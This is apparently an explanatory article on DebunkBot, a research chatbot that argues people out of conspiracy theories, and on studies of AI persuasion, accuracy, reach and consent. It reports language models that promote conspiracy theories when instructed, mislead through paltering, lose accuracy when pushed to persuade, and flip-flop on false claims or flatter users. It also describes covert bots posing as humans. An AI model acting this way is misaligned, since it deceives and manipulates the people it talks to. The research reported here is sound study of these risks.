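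Part of the reduction in the effect came from GPT-4o not promoting the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory once it began presenting accurate information, and belief fell by 14.4 points. When GPT-4o did argue for the theory, it still had about 64% of the effect that the standard model had without the instruction.

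It did this largely through paltering, a psychologists' term for using true statements to create a false impression. A model can pick out suspicious details, leave out the context that explains them, and let the reader draw the wrong conclusion. Even in the first two experiments, the most accurate quarter of bunking conversations, in which the model argued for a conspiracy theory, raised belief by about 11 points.

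GPT-5.2 behaved as if it had the accuracy instruction, although the researchers had allowed it to invent evidence. When told to argue for the theory, it did so in only 21% of conversations, argued against it in most of the others, and sometimes refused. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average. Claude, Gemini and Grok followed their instructions in 88% to 97% of conversations. Developers can evidently build a model that resists this kind of misuse, but in early 2026 most leading developers had not done so.

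The version of the website's prompt that Dollman reproduced does not mention accuracy. Adding an accuracy instruction would probably not make debunking much less effective, because debunking worked about as well with one. It might even help visitors whose beliefs are true, by letting the model concede when the evidence contradicts its argument, but nobody has tested this.

### Are more persuasive chatbots less accurate?

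Research on political persuasion provides much more data on whether more persuasive chatbots are also less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, including Rand as a senior author, had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The researchers then checked 466,769 claims, mostly with a language model whose ratings agreed well with professional fact-checkers' ratings, and rated 81% of them as accurate.

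Several of the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The most effective instruction was to provide a lot of facts and evidence, which was 27% more persuasive than just telling the model to be persuasive. But with this instruction, only 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate under the combination of methods that the researchers estimated would be most persuasive, compared with 16% on average.

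The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues found no link between inaccurate claims and persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. Telling one model to use fabricated information didn't make it more persuasive either, though this is weak evidence because the instruction increased inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In the bunking experiments, too, Gemini made more than twice as large a share of false claims as Claude when promoting conspiracy theories, but raised belief by less. A model pushed to produce many facts probably runs out of accurate ones and adds false claims.

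If so, a chatbot can become more persuasive without becoming less accurate. Among models that Hackenburg and colleagues had trained in the same way for conversation, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Debunking also has an advantage over political argument because there are usually plenty of true things to say against a false conspiracy theory. The greater danger is prompting a model to make the strongest possible case regardless of the evidence. The Kirk prompt came close to this with its instructions to Gemini to be ambitious and "make the strongest case you can", although it also included an instruction to focus on facts.

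Instructing a model to be truthful doesn't always keep it accurate. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include Costello, Pennycook and Rand, tested chatbots that argued for election candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. In all three countries, the models made more inaccurate claims when they supported candidates on the right. Rand told Scientific American that the pro-Trump model in particular "made way more inaccurate claims". *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the study, notes that this happened despite explicit instructions to stay truthful and attributes it to imbalances in what the models "know". An accuracy instruction doesn't give a model information it lacks, so it would do little for a DebunkBot visitor whose belief is true but hardly appears in the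 training text.

Visitors also can't count on noticing when the model is wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared human and AI persuaders who argued sometimes for a correct answer and sometimes for a wrong one. The humans were clearly more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer. The AI's advantage was smaller and not quite statistically significant, though the two estimates were too close to establish a real difference between humans and AI. There was clearer evidence that a record of helpful answers made the AI more persuasive later on but did little for the humans. A chatbot that is nearly always right may therefore be especially convincing when it makes a mistake.

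## Offering the chatbot to the public: reach, consent and influence at scale

The DebunkBot website has drawn far more people than the experiments did, but most of them never finished a conversation. Dollman reported over 30,000 visitors by January 2025, four months after the site opened. In an undated interview with American University, Costello said he thought 65,000 people had tried it, and he attributed much of the traffic to a New York Times article. Rand gave a figure of more than 100,000 in the Pioneers of AI podcast episode *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?*, and the episode notes give that number for 2025. He also said the team had done essentially nothing to promote the site.

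Only Dollman looked at how many people stayed. The "vast majority" of visitors left before completing a conversation, and the scale of his weekly chart shrinks about tenfold when he counts only those who finished. If that ratio held for the later total of 100,000 visitors, a rough guess would be 10,000 finished conversations, which is still several times the number of people in the Science experiments.

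### What the website data can and cannot show

The people who stayed were unusual. Their average age was 48, 89% were white, and more of them had a doctorate than had stopped at a high school diploma. Of those who reported a party preference, 68% leaned Democratic and 11.5% Republican. 34% of respondents opted out of having their data used for research. Dollman regrets this because people suspicious enough to withhold their answers are the ones a researcher of conspiracy theories would most like to study.

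After the chat, 61% of the people in Dollman's data were less certain of their theory, 23% were equally certain and 17% were more certain. The most common pair of ratings was 100 before and 100 after, given by 9% of people. Another 6% answered 0 both times, so they had never believed the theory. Some visitors claimed to believe the well-known joke that birds aren't real.

Rand told Pioneers of AI that website visitors changed their beliefs "as much or more" than the paid participants. His slides for the talk *Debunking Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories Using Human-AI Dialogues* likewise state that the visitors "replicate" the debunking effect. Both claims go further than the data allow. Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of the change would have happened anyway. People whom the chatbot annoyed may have closed the page before the second rating. Visitors who weren't answering seriously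 could also have entered a fall from 100 to 0 as easily as no change.

The website figures are still some evidence that the chatbot reduces belief. Ratings in the experiments' control groups hardly changed, so chance alone probably doesn't explain why falls in belief outnumbered rises by more than three to one. But those control groups consisted of paid participants who mostly took the task seriously, and it's hard to say how stable curious visitors' ratings would be. For the same reason, the 17% of visitors who became more certain are not good evidence that debunking backfires.

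The data are more useful for other questions, because visitors describe theories in their own words instead of choosing from a list, and they come from a group that researchers don't usually associate with conspiracy theories. The most mentioned topics in Dollman's count were September 11 (2,910 mentions), the Kennedy assassination (2,621) and COVID-19 (2,277). He also plans to sort visitors by whether they make no effort, joke, are hostile or engage sincerely, since he trusts only the sincere group's ratings.

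The site could also serve as an experiment. For example, it could randomly show visitors one of two landing pages so the researchers could see which led to less trolling. Dollman thinks that result would matter in itself. Costello has suggested to him a version called "EagleChat", with a design meant to appeal to a different crowd.

### Getting the chatbot in front of believers

A website that people must seek out will mostly reach the curious. Rand's simplest remedy is for believers' friends and relatives to send them the link, or to rehearse with the chatbot before a family dinner by typing in the arguments the believers are likely to make. He told Pioneers of AI that believers greatly overestimate how many people agree with them, partly because those around them change the subject to avoid a quarrel. With DebunkBot on a phone, a relative can disagree without having to know the evidence.

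When a relative introduces someone to DebunkBot, the relative's manner may matter more than their knowledge. In an interview carried by To Vima, Rand described new experiments, not yet written up, in which the AI was affirming, neutral or condescending. Condescension made the AI somewhat less persuasive when people knew it was an AI. When they thought they were talking to an expert, it didn't weaken the effect, but it made them less interested in talking. A condescending relative may therefore fail to get the conversation started. There seem to be no published trials of people using the site together.

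Advertising could reach believers who have no such relative. A search advertisement for DebunkBot could appear when someone looks up evidence that the moon landing was staged, but no results from such a campaign seem to exist. Researchers have used social media advertisements for simpler messages. In *Using AI to Engage People about Conspiracy Beliefs* (Hendrix, 2024), Rand described a study in which advertisements reminded 33 million Facebook users and 75,000 Twitter users to think about accuracy, and people then shared significantly less misinformation. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025) reports two campaigns aimed at a total of 967,640 users of X. Researchers can therefore buy a large audience, but a reminder takes seconds to read, whereas a DebunkBot user has to click, fill in a questionnaire and argue for several minutes.

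Bots that reply on social media avoid this problem because they respond where the claims are posted. Rand told the Wall Street Journal, in the same interview, that the team had built bots on Bluesky, a social network similar to X. The bots assess whether a tagged post is accurate and reply where the author and anyone else reading the comments can see. He said versions for X and Facebook were "coming soon". His slides show examples from Bluesky and X but give no results, and as of December 2026 the team does not appear to have published a field test of any of these bots.

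The closest evidence comes from commercial bots. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected all 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that X users sent to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings matched human fact-checkers' 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's did 57.7% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64% of the time. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, the AI fact-checks shifted beliefs about as much as professional ones had in earlier studies.

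However, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok. Knowing that it came from Perplexity had no such effect. On Bluesky, Rand described the danger as "different political tribes, different AI referees". A bot named DebunkBot could also end up trusted by only one side, especially if its users resemble the website's visitors.

X also lets AI write Community Notes, the short corrections that users attach to misleading posts. According to Poynter's *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, bots now write roughly half of them. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. This safeguard, which direct replies lack, can still fail. Columbia Journalism Review describes a false note about the No Kings protests by an AI contributor called Zesty Walnut Grackle. Sofia Rubinson, a senior editor at the misinformation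 tracker NewsGuard, said that people spread screenshots of the note before raters had finished evaluating it.

The instructions for the note-writing model in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) also require it to check whether a post is a joke and to return nothing if it can't find enough evidence. The DebunkBot prompt that Dollman reproduced has no equivalent safeguard. The omission is tolerable on a website where visitors have asked for an argument, but a bot that replies in public needs the option of not replying.

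### What DebunkBot adds to an ordinary chatbot

More than a billion people now use general chatbots, and any of them can ask about a conspiracy theory without filling in a questionnaire. The quality of the answer depends on the chatbot and the subject. In November 2024, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues at Queensland University of Technology tested versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok on nine conspiracy theories for *Just Asking Questions* (2025). They posed as casually curious users, and some of their questions assumed the theory was true, such as "Why did the CIA kill JFK?" Safeguards varied markedly, and companies seemed to have taken the most care over racist theories and those about national traumas such as September 11.

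Those models are now two years old. More recently, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots with false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse, which matters because people see them without choosing to consult a chatbot.

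Believers also argue back. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, describes a study in which a user kept repeating the same false statement to seven models. The models affirmed it in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses, and some switched back and forth. Rand has a similar worry. He considers the information from commercial chatbots "pretty good", but points out that they are also meant to give answers users like, so it is unclear when they will correct users and when they will flatter them.

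DebunkBot's prompt gives the model a side to argue, and visitors write down their reasons first, so the model has something specific to answer. These advantages are probably small for anyone willing to ask ChatGPT to argue against their theory. In *Just the Facts*, a model told only to inform people lowered belief about as much as one told to persuade them. Costello himself recommends checking strange claims with ChatGPT as a kind of "epistemic hygiene", like brushing one's teeth. No published experiment seems to have compared DebunkBot with a general chatbot that believers use in their own way, so the size of DebunkBot's advantage is unknown.

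People still need to check what either kind of chatbot tells them. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that the more conversational a chatbot was, the more people trusted it, even when it was badly wrong. Rand himself advised podcast listeners to check the sources.

### Open and hidden persuasion

DebunkBot's name and landing page make its purpose plain. The paid experiments were a little less open. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, but the researchers said the study was about how humans and AI discuss complicated topics. Rand told Hendrix that a debriefing reminded participants that an AI can make mistakes.

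There is a serious case for disclosing less. The people with the most harmful beliefs may be the least likely to visit a site called DebunkBot. In the vaccine study by Ballot and colleagues, belief fell further when people thought they were talking to a human. If a false belief about vaccines could kill someone, a brief deception might seem a minor harm by comparison.

People who know that an AI is trying to persuade them can discount what it writes and look for opposing arguments. Deception takes away that choice, and it would also give believers a true story about powerful people secretly manipulating them. In 2025, University of Zurich researchers faced public condemnation for using undisclosed AI accounts to argue with members of a Reddit forum.

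Hidden persuasion may not achieve much. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla reported an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. The open conversation was also far more concentrated, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of disclosure alone, but it suggests that slipping arguments into everyday chats is much less persuasive than a direct conversation like DebunkBot's. *Just the Facts* also found no clear loss of effect when participants knew the AI's aim in advance.

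Rand fears a more personal kind of influence. He described to Hendrix a language model that messages someone while posing as a lonely stranger who wants to chat, then asks for money or praises a presidential candidate after two weeks of friendly conversation. The economic policy experiment offers only modest reassurance about this, because its chatbot did not pose as a friend.

### Private beliefs and uninvited replies

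A visitor to DebunkBot may type something they would not tell their family. Rand calls the frankness of anonymous surveys "a feature not a bug", since it lets the AI respond to what people really think. That frankness also makes the records sensitive. Costello told American University that the tool would be "totally private" if the team ran it outside a research context, implying that it is not totally private now. He gave Dollman access to the data, and Dollman posted some of the more entertaining answers on a public web page.

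Visitors agree to a consent paragraph and can withhold their data from the research. The company that runs the model still receives what they write, because the model needs the text to generate a reply. The data are valuable to researchers because conversations with people who chose to come are hard to collect in any other way. A version that stored nothing might keep some of the suspicious people who now leave, but researchers would learn nothing from their conversations.

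Consent is harder to obtain on social media. When someone tags a debunking bot under a stranger's post, the stranger has not asked for the reply. The best defence of replying anyway is that the stranger made the claim in public and other readers have an interest in seeing it answered. On this view, a bot needs no more permission to reply than a person does.

1cademy's *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking* describes an earlier experiment that backfired. Researchers built Twitter bots that looked like the accounts of white men and spent three months gathering followers for them. In January and February 2020, the bots replied publicly to people who had shared misinformation, linking to the fact-checking site Snopes. They sent 1,586 corrections before Twitter suspended them. People who received a correction went on to share lower-quality news. The bots posed as humans and sent only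 a brief correction, on average 81 days after the original post, so a prompt and detailed reply from a labelled AI might do better. But a good result in private conversations doesn't guarantee the same in public, where backing down is embarrassing.

FitzGerald and colleagues raise a related objection, citing the philosopher M R. X. Dentith's argument that fact-checks can show a lack of empathy for a community's genuine concerns and alienate the people they are meant to reach. Susan Benesch of the Dangerous Speech Project, which studies people who argue against hatred and falsehoods online, takes what Hendrix called a "dim view" of language models doing this work themselves. She would prefer that they help the humans who already do it. Rand agreed that a model could suggest things for a person to write. This would keep a human responsible for each reply but give up much of the speed and scale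 that make bots attractive.

### Who decides what needs debunking

On the website, visitors choose which belief to discuss and can leave at any time. This is probably the best answer to the charge that DebunkBot polices opinion, but it is weaker when someone else chooses the belief. Renault and colleagues found that both Democrats and Republicans were more likely to request fact-checks of posts by Republicans. Both bots in the study also rated Republican posts as inaccurate more often, including Grok, which Republicans prefer. The researchers note that professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary people have shown the same pattern. A bot could judge posts even-handedly and still spend most of its time correcting one party.

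The choice of research subjects raises the same issue. The ADL supported Rabb and colleagues' study of antisemitic conspiracy theories. Few people would object to that target, but Rand's slides also list dialogues that increased donations to an environmental charity and support for having an overdose prevention centre nearby. In another experiment, the AI argued to Republicans that structural causes, such as the legacy of slavery, help explain the wealth gap between white and Black Americans. Among those who had rejected such explanations, Rand said, acceptance rose by 15 or 20 percentage points. He sees this as giving people evidence they had never heard. But whether to open an overdose prevention centre is partly a question of values, so a method that works on false beliefs can evidently also change opinions where neither side is simply wrong.

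Rand doesn't claim to have a solution. He told Hendrix about a student from China who thought that conspiracy theories are typically the true things a government wants to hide. He replied that the problem applies to all content moderation, because someone always has to decide what to act on. In his team's national poll, Americans across the political spectrum saw experts and fact-checkers as the most legitimate people to decide, followed by crowds, with AI well behind. An AI that both selects and rebuts claims would therefore start with little public trust. Rand also says that bad actors will use the technology to spread falsehoods regardless of what researchers do, so researchers should develop good uses as well.

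### Relying on a company's model

Google has much of the control over how DebunkBot's model behaves, because the site now uses Gemini. Bittel describes the switch from GPT-4 as an improvement, and newer models generally know more. The team can also change supplier if a model gets worse. But the site's reputation still comes largely from experiments with GPT-4, and the researchers don't seem to have published an evaluation of the website with Gemini.

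A model's owner can change its behaviour without telling anyone. Rand warned in the To Vima interview that a company might instruct a chatbot not to be entirely accurate or neutral. A chatbot's set-up can also affect its answers without any bad intent. The public Grok bot on X agreed with fact-checkers about 55% of the time, but Rand reported that Grok 4 agreed with them 64% of the time when the researchers queried it directly through the API.

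Suspicious visitors may also care who runs the site. DebunkBot's team page discloses that Rand advises Google, Meta, TikTok and the American and British governments. The chatbot itself runs on a Google model. These ties are not evidence that any of these organizations influences the chatbot, but they could add to the suspicions of a visitor who believes that technology companies and governments conspire together. Running an open-weight model on the team's own computers would end the dependence on Google and keep visitors' text away from it, but the team would have to pay for the computing and check the model's accuracy itself.
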